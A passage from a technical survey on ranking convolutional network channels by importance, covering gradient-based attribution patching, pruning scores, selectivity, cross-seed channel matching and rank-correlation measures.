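| Source into base | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Base into source | −4 | −6 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

On the base image, A's ReLU is off, so a slight change in $a$ has no effect and the gradient is 0. The estimate ranks B first, although A's true effect is more than twice as large. On the source image, the ReLU is on. The estimate gets the order right but overstates A's effect by half, because it extends the fall in $y$ past the point where the ReLU switches off.

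Averaging the sizes of the two estimates gives 3 for A and 1.5 for B, which is the right order. This takes one more backward pass per pair and often helps, but it can't help when the gradient is zero at both ends. For example, if A's contribution levelled off once $a$ passed 2, both gradients would be 0, so the estimate for A would be 0 even though A has an effect.

Copying a map before ReLU has the same effect as copying it after, but the estimate can depend on where we take the gradient. Suppose a channel is −1 before ReLU on the base image and 2 on the source image. The gradient before ReLU is 0, so the estimate is 0. After ReLU, the channel goes from 0 to 2, and the estimate can be nonzero. Channels that are silent on the base image are common, and taking the gradient after ReLU is clearly better for them.

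Cirillo and colleagues acknowledge that attribution patching is less accurate than actual interventions, and their own example suggests that its estimates can be far off. They trained a six-layer convolutional autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input image, to a mean squared error of 0.004. They then used the gradient to estimate how much this error would change if they zeroed each layer's activations. The largest estimate was 0.00089, for the last layer. But unless the network has connections that skip layers, zeroing a whole layer would make it produce the same image for every input, which would raise the error far more. The estimates might still rank the layers sensibly, but they can't be taken as the sizes of the effects.

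### Taylor scores and the oracle ranking

Research on pruning arrived at the same formula with the aim of removing channels cheaply. Setting $a$ to zero and using the loss $C$ as the output gives the score that Molchanov and colleagues proposed in 2016,

$$\Theta_c = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial C}{\partial h_c(i,j)}\,h_c(i,j)\right|,$$

where $M$ is the number of positions in the map. They compute it for each image separately and then average over images.

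The absolute value is essential because the sum inside it is the derivative of the loss with respect to a factor that multiplies the whole map. Training can scale a channel up or down by changing the next layer's weights, so by the end of training this derivative averages roughly zero over the training images for every channel. A signed average would therefore make every channel look unimportant, even those whose removal would greatly increase the loss. The average absolute value avoids this, but it measures how much the sum varies from image to image. Molchanov and colleagues show that, for normally distributed sums with a mean of zero, this average equals the standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Training doesn't drive the gradient of a logit difference to zero in the same way, so attribution patching can keep the sign.

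They compared the scores with a ranking they called the *oracle*, which they made by removing each feature map in turn, recording the change in loss, and sorting the maps by that change. One version used the signed change and another the absolute change. They computed the oracle for a VGG-16 that they had fine-tuned to a test accuracy of 72.2 per cent on nearly 6,000 photographs of 200 bird species. In their pruning experiments, which alternated between removing one map and training the network further, the Taylor score worked better than the size of the weights or activations.

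That tests how useful the scores are for pruning. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) compares the orders more directly. It defines a channel's importance as the squared change in loss when the channel is removed. The estimate is the squared derivative of the loss with respect to a gate on the channel, which is a multiplier fixed at 1. On ResNets and DenseNets trained on ImageNet, the rank correlation between estimated and measured importance was above 0.93, much higher than for earlier methods.

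They also checked the oracle in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Its first layer had only 16 channels, so they could try every combination of channels to remove. For small numbers of channels, the best combination was not significantly better than removing the least important channel, measuring again, and repeating. When they pruned several layers of the same network, the oracle did best, closely followed by an estimate that includes the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, and then by the first-order estimate.

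A correlation of 0.93 is strong evidence that gradients can substitute for zero ablation when the output is the loss, but weaker evidence that they can rank channels within a single layer. If the calculation pools channels from many layers, some of the agreement may come from differences between layers. For example, suppose a network has two layers of 32 channels, and every channel in the first matters more than every channel in the second. A score that put the layers in the right order, but ordered the channels within each layer at random, would have an average rank correlation of 0.75 with the oracle.

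The name "oracle" is also misleading if the aim is to choose channels for pruning. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compared the training loss just after pruning with the final test accuracy after further training. Kendall's coefficient, another rank correlation, was 0.02 for a ResNet56 trained on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-100, and 0.19 for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. For VGG19, choosing filters by the oracle was worse than choosing at random. Success at pruning is therefore poor evidence that a score predicts the effect of an intervention. The oracle could still be a good measure of which channels a trained network relies on, because further training can change which ones those are.

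### Filter size and activity

The simplest substitute is the norm of a filter's weights, roughly the square root of the sum of their squares. It needs no images. The reasoning is that a filter with small weights produces small activations, which can't have much influence.

A filter's norm is a flawed score because the next layer can amplify small activations. Suppose we multiply all the weights and the bias of one filter by 10, and divide the next layer's weights for its channel by 10. Since ReLU turns $10x$ into 10 times $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the network's output is the same on every image. The filter's norm is now ten times as large and may have moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The effect of patching the channel hasn't changed, and neither has the gradient estimate, because the gradient is a tenth of its old value and the difference in activation is ten times as large. The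 norm is even less meaningful when batch normalisation follows the filter, because dividing by the channel's own standard deviation cancels out the scale of the filter's weights.

The norm can work because trained networks are not rescaled arbitrarily. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which Molchanov and colleagues noted in 2016 pushes the weights of unimportant filters towards zero. But in 2019 they found a significant gap between decisions based on weights and the best single removal. They trace doubts about using weights to 1988, when Mozer proposed using the gradient of a gate instead.

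Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, offer some evidence that a channel's filter norm predicts the effect of patching it. They patched channels in the first layer of three image classifiers, one of which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Each source image was the base image plus a small perturbation designed to cause a misclassification. In a ResNet20 with 16 first-layer channels, patching one channel lowered accuracy by up to 19 per cent. Patching three particular channels lowered it by 98 per cent, though most other sets of three had little effect. Channels with larger filter norms tended to rank higher.

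The design favours this result because, in the first layer, the change in a channel is just the filter applied to the disturbance, so a larger filter produces a larger change. The correlation also rests on fewer independent observations than plotted points. Coppola and Lee plotted each channel once for every number of channels patched together, from 1 to 15, and a channel's rank stayed fairly stable across these numbers. Each of the two networks with 16 channels in the layer therefore has up to 240 points but only 16 filters. The result is a reason to look at the norm in first layers, but it doesn't show that the norm is reliable in deeper ones.

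Scores based on activity have a related weakness. A channel's average activation also grows tenfold in the rescaling example. The share of positions where the channel is zero does not change, but it does not reflect the channel's outgoing weights. A very active channel can have almost no effect on a comparison between two classes, as in the first section's arithmetic.

### Class selectivity

The selectivity index described earlier compares a channel's average activation on the class that activates it most with its average on the others. Because the index is a ratio, rescaling the channel's activations doesn't change it. But it too leaves out the layers after the channel. If two channels have identical feature maps, but the next layer gives one a large weight and the other zero, they are equally selective even though only the first affects the output.

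Morcos and colleagues found that the index's rank correlation with the effect of zeroing was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks and 0.095 in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Selectivity therefore barely predicted the order in the MNIST networks. Selective channels showed no advantage in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet either. Mutual information, which is also high for channels that carry information about several classes, gave similar results.

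The CIFAR-10 correlation of −0.428 pools all the layers. Selectivity rose with depth, while removing a channel did more damage in early layers. These two trends alone would produce a negative correlation, even if selectivity were unrelated to the effect within each layer. The lack of any relationship within the later layers is therefore more relevant to ranking the channels of the last convolutional layer than the pooled correlation is.

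Later studies complicate this. As described in earlier sections, Zhou and colleagues and Chouman and colleagues found that selective channels can matter a great deal for particular classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews further conflicting results. Amjad and colleagues also found a poor match between selectivity and the measured effect when they removed units one at a time, but selectivity appeared beneficial when they removed many units cumulatively. Ukita found that removing channels with a strong preference for edges at a particular angle reduced accuracy more than removing channels with a weak preference. Redundancy could explain part of the conflict.

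Leavitt and Morcos instead changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity index, and trained 20 networks from different seeds for each setting. Reducing selectivity raised the test accuracy of a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by more than 2 per cent. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by only 2 per cent. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network and dataset they tried.

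These experiments show that networks don't need selective channels to classify well. The selective channels in an ordinary network could still have large effects, since one network may rely on something that another doesn't need. In a network where every channel's selectivity index is close to zero, the index can barely rank the channels, even if some matter much more than others.

### Intervening on a fitted copy

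Narendra and colleagues intervened on a statistical model of the network instead of the network itself. They reduced each feature map to its norm, a single number that is large when the map contains large values. For each filter, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the norm of its map from the norms of all the maps in the previous layer. To include the effects of interventions in the data, they set a random 10 per cent of a layer's filters to zero in some runs. Linking the regressions from layer to layer gives a simplified copy of the network that can classify images. To score a filter, they set its norm to zero in the copy and recorded how much the copy's accuracy fell.

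For the first convolutional layer of a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10, this method rated filters 15, 11 and 20 as most important and filters 8, 55 and 10 as least important. Whether this ranking holds for the network itself depends on how closely the copy matches it. Narendra and colleagues checked the match by comparing accuracies.

| Network | Accuracy of the fitted copy | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|
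| VGG19 | 0.902 | 0.910 |
| LeNet5 | 0.830 | 0.706 |
| ResNet32 | 0.727 | 0.924 |

The ResNet32 result is hard to defend, although they considered these figures satisfactory. If both accuracies come from the same images, the copy's predictions must differ from the network's on at least 19.7 per cent of them. A filter's effect in the copy may then have little relation to its effect in the network. The LeNet5 copy scores higher than the original, but this also casts doubt on it, because a faithful copy would reproduce the network's mistakes. Its predictions must differ from the network's on at least 12.4 per cent of images.

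The copy's accuracy is closest to the original's for VGG19, the network whose filters were ranked. But two models with similar accuracy can give different answers. The copy has an error rate of 9.8 per cent and the network 9 per cent, so they could disagree on up to 18.8 per cent of images if their mistakes never overlapped. They could also agree on every image while the filters are intact and respond differently once one is set to zero. The copy discards the spatial layout of each map, and its linear equations cannot represent backup channels or channels that only work together.

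Another of their results shows how errors build up. In an alternative version that reduced each map to a single yes-or-no value, the best method predicted these values correctly 98.7 per cent of the time on average, yet the complete copy classified images worse than random guessing. Good predictions for individual filters therefore don't guarantee that the copy behaves like the network.

Narendra and colleagues did not publish an ablation of the ranked filters in VGG19 itself, although zeroing a filter in the frozen network requires no retraining. They list the three most and three least important filters in each of nine layers, so zeroing those 54 filters would have been enough for a first check. Without that check, the ranking describes only the fitted copy. A similar ranking for ResNet32 would deserve little confidence.

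### Ranking by where a channel's image falls

One score that has been tested by ablation comes from *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026). The method converts each channel's activations on an image into an image-sized pattern. It sends the activations backwards through the frozen network, using the same derivatives as a backward pass, and small trained corrections adjust the scale and offset of the signal.

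Shu then chose a region of one photograph, the tail of a Birman cat, and computed the share of each pattern's energy (its squared pixel values) that fell inside the region. Birmans are one of the breeds the network could recognise. Shu ranked the channels by this share and removed them in that order on all test images of Birmans. For comparison, Shu also removed them in reverse order and in 50 random orders. With 70 per cent of the channels removed, the network's probability for "Birman" was as follows.

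| Channels removed first | Probability of "Birman" |
|---|---|
| Largest share of energy in the tail | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.83 |
| Smallest share of energy in the tail | 0.88 |

The score contains some information about what the network uses, even though it doesn't use the classifier's weights for any class. A ranking from one photograph also carried over to other cats of the same breed. However, the test covers only one region and one breed, and removing channels cumulatively tests only the broad order. The same result could arise if the top channels mattered more as a group but their order within the group was random. The preprint doesn't report how well the score correlates with the effects of removing channels individually. Nor does it compare the score in this test with the gradient estimate, which also needs only a backward pass and takes the output into account.

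Elsewhere in the paper, Shu reports that choosing the most active channels did slightly worse than choosing channels at random. Shu kept only 2 per cent of the channels in the last layer of a ConvNeXt network and trained a new linear classifier on them. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 80.17 per cent with the most active channels, 80.72 per cent on average with random channels, and 82.20 per cent with a selection rule that also avoided channels with overlapping responses. Because the classifier was new, these figures do not measure how much the original network relied on its channels, but they show that even a plausible score needs to be compared with a random baseline.

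Checking any of these scores directly takes far fewer interventions than a full ranking. In a layer of 512 channels, one can overwrite 50 random channels and the 10 with the highest scores, then compare the measured effects with the predicted ones. The random channels show whether the score gets the overall order right, and the top 10 show whether the channels it ranks highest have large effects. The check should use the same replacement values, output measure and images as the ranking that the score would replace, because a score that predicts how zeroing a channel changes the loss may not predict how patching it changes the logit difference.

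## Which channel in one run corresponds to which in another

Comparing rankings between seeds requires a rule for pairing channels, because their numbering is arbitrary in each run. A poor rule can hide the agreement between identical rankings, and a circular rule, which pairs channels using the rankings themselves, can make unrelated rankings appear to match.

### What a seed controls

A seed sets the starting point of a pseudo-random number generator. A training program uses these numbers for several purposes.

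- *Initial weights.* Every filter starts with small random values.
- *Data order.* The program shuffles the training images before each pass through them, which decides which images share a batch.
- *Augmentation.* Many programs shift, rotate or crop each image at random.
- *Dropout.* Networks trained with it need a new random choice of units at each step.

Two runs with the same seed can still differ because of the hardware. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and they round after each addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 equals 1. Rounding differences are usually far smaller than this, but each one affects the next update of the two networks' weights, and over thousands of updates their weights can diverge. Most deep learning libraries have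 a deterministic mode that prevents this but is often slower.

To vary one source at a time, the program needs a separately seeded random number generator for each, because changing the seed of a shared generator changes everything at once. One could train a baseline network and then, for each of the four sources, four more networks in which only that source's seed changes. That takes 17 networks and gives five networks, or ten pairs, per source. A few extra runs with every seed fixed would measure the variation due to hardware. Repeating the design from a second baseline is worthwhile, since data order may matter more from some initial weights than from others.

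Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, changed the initial weights and the batch order together, so their results don't show how much each contributes to the differences between networks.

### Swapping two channels leaves the function unchanged

Suppose that a layer has two channels,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 * x + \beta_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 * x + \beta_2),$$

where $*$ means applying a filter. Output $k$ of the next layer, before its own ReLU, is

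$$y_k = g_{k1} * h_1 + g_{k2} * h_2 + d_k.$$

Now build a second network by exchanging the two filters and their biases, and exchanging the next layer's weights to match. So $w_1' = w_2$, $\beta_1' = \beta_2$ and $g_{k1}' = g_{k2}$, and the same with 1 and 2 reversed. Then $h_1' = h_2$ and $h_2' = h_1$, which gives

$$y_k' = g_{k2} * h_2 + g_{k1} * h_1 + d_k = y_k.$$

The two networks give the same output on every image, although their channels have different numbers. (If the layer has batch normalisation, its settings must move with the channels. In a residual network, the layers whose outputs are added together must all use the same order.)

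Any reordering of 64 channels is a series of such swaps, so a single layer has $64!$, or about $1.3\times10^{89}$, equivalent versions. Ainsworth and colleagues count about $10^{35160}$ for all of VGG-16.

When two runs draw their initial weights independently, channel 12 in one has no special relation to channel 12 in the other. The program draws every channel's initial weights from the same distribution, so a set of initial weights and a copy with its channels reordered are equally likely. Training the reordered copy on the same data produces the same final network with its channels reordered, so both orderings of the final network are equally likely too.

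Comparing the rankings by channel number is then uninformative. For two unrelated orderings of $K$ channels, the rank correlation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{K-1}$, which is 0.13 for 64 channels, so about 95 per cent of values fall between −0.25 and 0.25. This holds even if both networks rely on the same 64 patterns in the same order of importance. A correlation of 0.04 is therefore no evidence that rankings are unstable, and averaging over more pairs of networks only brings it closer to 0. A correlation of 0.6 would be worth investigating, because chance almost never produces it. The most likely cause is that the runs weren't independent, for example because the program loaded the same initial weights twice.

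### Runs with a common starting point

The argument fails when runs share their initial weights or start from the same *pretrained checkpoint*, a saved network that is trained further for a new task. Channel 12, for example, then starts out identical in every run. Whether it still matches channel 12 in the other runs after training depends on how far the weights move, and short fine-tuning with small updates often moves them little.

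One can easily check whether the channel numbering carries over between two runs by matching the channels without using their numbers and counting how many pair with the channel of the same number. A random one-to-one pairing produces one such match on average, however many channels there are. If 60 out of 64 channels match this way, the numbering carries over and one can use it directly.

A channel's initial weights may influence its eventual role even when the two networks start from different weights. Ainsworth and colleagues cite concurrent work in which a reordering of channels that aligned two networks after training also aligned them at initialisation.

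Agreement between runs with a common start supports a narrower conclusion. Ten networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint are ten samples of fine-tuning but only one of pretraining, so a ranking they share may be specific to that checkpoint. In the 17-network design, runs that differ only in data order also share their initial weights. If the experimenter matches channels by number in those runs but by activations in the others, the two comparisons differ in matching method as well as in the source of randomness. Using the same method throughout avoids this.

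### Matching by activations

The usual way to match channels is to look for those that respond alike to the same images.

1. Choose images of all ten digits, separate from those used for the effect scores. With only 7s and 1s, two channels might correlate strongly just because both prefer 7s.
2. Run both networks on these images and record the feature maps of the same layer.
3. For each channel, join its values at all positions on all images into one long list.
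4. Compute the correlation $r_{cd}$ between every channel $c$ of the first network and every channel $d$ of the second, which gives 4,096 correlations for 64 channels.
5. Find the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the largest total correlation,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{c} r_{c,\pi(c)}.$$

6. Compare the effect score of channel $c$ in the first network with that of channel $\pi^*(c)$ in the second.

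Trying all $10^{89}$ pairings in step 5 is impossible, but this is a *linear assignment problem*, for which fast exact algorithms exist.

Correlation is a suitable measure because it doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, which can differ widely between networks. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) found a channel for horizontal lines with an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar channels in two others averaged 27.2 and 26.9. When they also tried mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. Ainsworth and colleagues preferred to minimise the squared difference between the activations, which gives more weight to very active channels, but found that correlations worked equally well.

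### Other rules for choosing partners

*Greedy matching* pairs each channel in network A with the most similar channel in network B, even if another channel in A is already paired with it. Suppose two channels in each network have these correlations.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Greedy matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because this gives a higher total than the other pairing (1.6 versus 1.0), even though it separates the most similar pair in the table. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a stricter rule and keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's nearest neighbour. Here, that rule pairs A1 with B1 and leaves A2 and B2 unmatched.

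Greedy matching is a poor basis for comparing rankings because it can match two channels in one run to the same channel in the other, so that one channel's effect score counts twice and another's is left out. It also favours large networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example with two networks of three neurons each, whose responses are unrelated, and a third network that contains copies of all six neurons. Greedy matching gives each small network a perfect score against the large one, although the two small networks score zero against each other.

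The rules differ mostly on weak matches. In the first layer of the networks that Li and colleagues studied, greedy and one-to-one matching gave the same partner for most channels with high correlations, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared the rules on *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express a language model's activations as many features with only a few active at once. When they counted a feature as matched if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7, the sets of features matched by the two rules had a Jaccard overlap of 0.978.

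*Soft matching* lets a channel divide its weight among several partners, which is useful when the networks differ in size. Khosla and Williams describe it as a transport problem in which each of the $N_x$ channels in one network supplies $1/N_x$ units of material and each of the $N_y$ channels in the other needs $1/N_y$. The match is the plan that minimizes the total amount moved, weighted by the dissimilarity between the sending and receiving channels. With equal numbers of channels, the best plan is generally a one-to-one pairing, so soft matching adds nothing when the runs differ only in their seeds.

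Soft matching still requires every channel to have a partner. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, allow a fraction of the channels to stay unmatched. In one simulation, they compared a reference set of 100 units with two candidates. The first contained all 100 reference units plus 60 units of noise, and the second contained only 80 of the reference units among its 100. Soft matching scored the second candidate higher, at 0.415 against 0.339, because the noise units in the first also needed partners. Partial matching scored the first higher, at 0.715 against 0.645. It also requires choosing what fraction to match, which they set at the point where matching more units starts to sharply increase the mismatch between partners.

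*Many-to-many matching* pairs groups of channels. Li and colleagues linked channels with correlated activations, within and between networks, and divided the resulting graph into clusters. One cluster in the second layer contained four channels from one network and three from another, all responding to green objects. To compare effects between such clusters, one should overwrite all of a group's channels at once, because adding up the single-channel effects can give the wrong total when channels compensate for each other.

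### Matching by weights

Channels can also be matched by their filter weights, without any images. In the first layer, two filters with similar weights compute similar maps, since both networks receive the same pixels. In deeper layers, each filter has a slice of weights for every incoming channel, so comparing two filters requires knowing how the previous layer's channels match.

Ainsworth and colleagues therefore look for reorderings of the channels in all layers that together make the two sets of weights as similar as possible. They prove that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. Their approximate method fixes the channel order in every layer except one and finds the best order for that layer, which is again a linear assignment problem. It then moves to another layer and repeats until nothing changes. This takes seconds to a few minutes.

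They wanted to merge networks by averaging the weights, so they judged a match by its *loss barrier*. This is how far the loss rises, along a straight line between the two sets of weights, above the average of its values at the two ends. On handwritten digits, matching removed the barrier. On ImageNet, it reduced the barrier by 67 per cent. In VGG-16 and ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the barrier disappeared only in versions several times wider than the standard ones. They could not tell whether the search had missed a good reordering of the narrower networks or none existed.

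A low barrier is good evidence for the matching as a whole but weak evidence for any single pair, since two channels with little influence on the output could swap partners without changing the loss much. Activations are also more relevant to a ranking, because the effect of patching a channel depends on how it responds to images.

Five seeds give ten pairs of networks, and the matches between them may contradict each other. Channel 12 of the first network might match channel 40 of the second, which matches channel 7 of the third, while channel 12 matches channel 9 of the third directly. The method that Ainsworth and colleagues propose for several networks repeatedly aligns each one with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that averaging networks before they are aligned usually produces a bad network, and merges them two at a time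 instead. To compare rankings, it is simpler to match each pair of networks separately and use the contradictions to measure how good the matches are. Following the matches from the first network to the second, then to the third and back to the first, should lead back to the starting channel. With random matches among 64 channels, this happens one time in 64.

### How many channels found a partner

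Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet from different random initialisations. The architecture followed AlexNet, with five convolutional layers, and the networks' accuracies were between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. They then correlated each layer's channels between networks, over the full validation set and all positions in the feature maps. The table gives their results for one pair of networks. The last column is the matched share multiplied by the number of channels.

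| Layer | Channels | Share with no match above 0.5 | Channels with a match, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 80 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 161 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 142 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 31 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 64 |

Some channels had nearly perfect counterparts, but most channels in the last three layers didn't. The threshold isn't strict, since a correlation of 0.5 means that one channel accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. A comparison of rankings for the last convolutional layer of these networks would be sound for only about a quarter of its channels.

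These figures describe one old architecture and one dataset. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, criticise research on this question in general for relying on a few models and a single measure of similarity. Li and colleagues also chose and scored their matches on the same images, but they used so many images and positions that this should have inflated the correlations very little. The share of matched channels could be much higher or lower in a small digit classifier.

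### Missing and divided partners

A channel without a partner may still compute something that the other network also computes. Li and colleagues tried to predict each channel of one network from a weighted sum of channels in the other, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. The prediction used 4.7 channels on average in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. The other network often had the same information but divided it differently among its channels. In the last three layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not explain why.

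Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate how much correlations between channels fall when a channel mixes several features. If each channel in one network responds to a single feature, and a channel in the other responds equally to three unrelated features, the best possible correlation between them is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. If one network combines features 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other combines 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, even the best pairs correlate at only 0.5. Two networks could therefore represent exactly the same features and still fail the threshold that Li and colleagues used.

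Longon and colleagues also trained small networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks trained from different seeds mixed the features they shared in different ways, and almost no neuron had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. Comparing sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons greatly increased the match for networks with 16 and 32 neurons but reduced it for those with 8, probably because the smallest networks had few features in common.

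Comparing rankings can be misleading when one network splits a signal across two channels and the other carries it in one. Suppose one channel in network A detects the top bar of a 7 and has an effect of 2, which ranks it first. In network B, two channels each carry half of this signal and each have an effect of 1, which ranks them fifth and sixth. One-to-one matching pairs A's channel with one of these two and pairs the other with an unrelated leftover channel from A. The rankings then disagree for both pairs, even though both networks rely on the top bar to the same extent.

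The share of matched units also depends on how many units there are. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 15 features from five seeds and found partners for 93.3 per cent of the features on average. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share was 91.8 per cent for autoencoders with 512 features and 54.5 per cent for those with 32,768. These results come from language models and text embeddings rather than convolutional channels, but they are a reason for caution when comparing match rates between narrow and wide layers.

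### Matches by chance

The largest of 64 correlations can be fairly high even when none of the channels correspond. With one number per channel per image and 50 images, correlations between unrelated channels have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the largest of 64 is typically about 0.33. With 5,000 images, the largest is typically about 0.03. Recording whole feature maps gives more numbers per image, but neighbouring positions on the same image are far from independent.

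The remedy is to choose the matches on one set of images and measure their correlations on another. Longon and colleagues do this with five-fold cross-validation, using each fifth of the images once as the test set. If the average correlation drops from 0.6 on the first set to 0.2 on the second, most of the apparent similarity was noise.

Even on held-out images, two channels can correlate for reasons unrelated to what they specifically detect. Handwritten digits are in the middle of the picture, so any two channels that respond to ink will correlate when their activations are compared across every position. To measure this effect, one can pair network A's maps on each image with network B's maps on a different, randomly chosen image, and then repeat the matching. This keeps the typical layout but removes any link between particular images. The remaining correlation is the baseline that the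 original matches should exceed.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measures how consistently the dimensions of one model's representation recur in 162 trained vision models. Trained models scored 0.196, compared with baselines of 0.030 for random noise and 0.031 for a representation built directly from the pixels. The recurrence in trained models was therefore well above what chance or the images alone would produce.

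A third baseline mixes the channels of one network by a random rotation, which preserves the layer's information but destroys the individual channels. Khosla and Williams did this gradually with ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The matching score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers, so individual channels corresponded better across networks than random mixtures of them did.

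The rotated baseline can vary with network size. A 2024 study of GPT-2 by Gurnee and colleagues scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in a model trained from another seed, minus its highest correlation with randomly rotated neurons. According to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons passed the study's threshold. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that a smaller share of neurons could pass in a larger model because the rotated baseline is higher, even if the neurons recur just as reliably across seeds.

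### Matching by effect size

If the channels of two networks are paired by the size of their effects, largest with largest, second with second, and so on, the rank correlation between the paired effects is exactly 1 for any two networks, even if one was trained on digits and the other on randomly labelled noise. This correlation therefore can't show whether the paired channels correspond.

Testing these pairs on fresh images doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each network's ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with its own ranking on new images. If the experimenter pairs the channels by rank on the first set, their ranks on the second set will correlate at about $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ even if the two networks have nothing in common, because this correlation reflects only the reliability of the two rankings. Choosing the matching method, layer or threshold that gives the best agreement between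 effects introduces a weaker form of the same bias.

Matching by weights can also be partly circular. The method of Ainsworth and colleagues compares a channel's outgoing weights as well as its incoming ones. In the last convolutional layer of the digit classifier, the outgoing weights include those for 7 and 1, which help determine the patching effect. Comparing only the incoming weights for that layer avoids the circularity.

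Activation matching doesn't use outgoing weights, but it isn't fully independent of the effect of intervening on a channel. With a linear read-out, that effect depends partly on the change in the channel's average activation, and the activations of well-matched channels change in proportion to each other. Agreement between their effects therefore shows mainly that both networks give the same pattern a similar weight, which is a legitimate finding about what they rely on.

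### Reporting the quality of the matches

Any comparison of rankings between seeds should report the correlations of the matched pairs on held-out images, the same correlations for a chance baseline, and the share of channels with an acceptable match. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether low agreement reflects different rankings or bad matches.

Leaving out poorly matched channels can change the rank correlation between two runs a lot. Suppose that 40 of 64 channels have true counterparts with exactly the same relative importance in both networks, and that one-to-one matching pairs the other 24 at random. If both groups are spread evenly through the rankings, the overall rank correlation will be about 40/64, or 0.63. Leaving out the 24 raises it to 1. Both figures are worth reporting, preferably at several match-quality thresholds fixed before looking at the effects.

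Leaving out unmatched channels limits the conclusion to the matched ones, so it also matters how much of the total effect the omitted channels account for. Omitting the 24 channels matters little if their effects are small. But if they include the three highest-ranked channels in either network, even perfect agreement among the other 40 is weak evidence about whether the two networks rely on the same things.

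## How to measure agreement between two rankings

Each matched channel has two ranks, one from each network. How well the two rankings agree depends on which differences count as serious. Suppose five channels rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in network A and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in network B. The same two channels rank highest in both networks, but in opposite order.

### Four measures

*Spearman's correlation* is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks. If there are no ties,

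$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_c d_c^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference between the two ranks of channel $c$ and $n$ is the number of channels. In the example, the differences are −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1. Their squares add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

*Kendall's correlation* is the number of channel pairs that have the same order in both networks' rankings, minus the number that have opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five channels make ten pairs, so if eight have the same order and two have opposite orders, the correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

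Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau use different scales, so the lower of the two values doesn't mean less agreement. In *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010) argue that the two are not equivalent and find striking differences in their bias and variance. A Spearman value from one study therefore can't be compared directly with a Kendall value from another.

*Top-k overlap* is the share of the top $k$ channels that the two rankings have in common. In the example, it is 0 for $k=1$, 1 for $k=2$ and 0.75 for $k=4$.

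*Rank-biased overlap* is a weighted average of the top-k overlap at every depth, with the most weight at the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete or share only some of their members. The formula, which Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, write in an equivalent form, is

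$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d\, p^{\,d-1}.$$

Here $A_d$ is the overlap between the two rankings' top $d$ channels, and $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights shrink. If $A_d$ stays at 1 beyond the fifth channel, the example scores 0.88 with $p = 0.9$ but 0.48 with $p = 0.5$, which puts half of the weight on first place.

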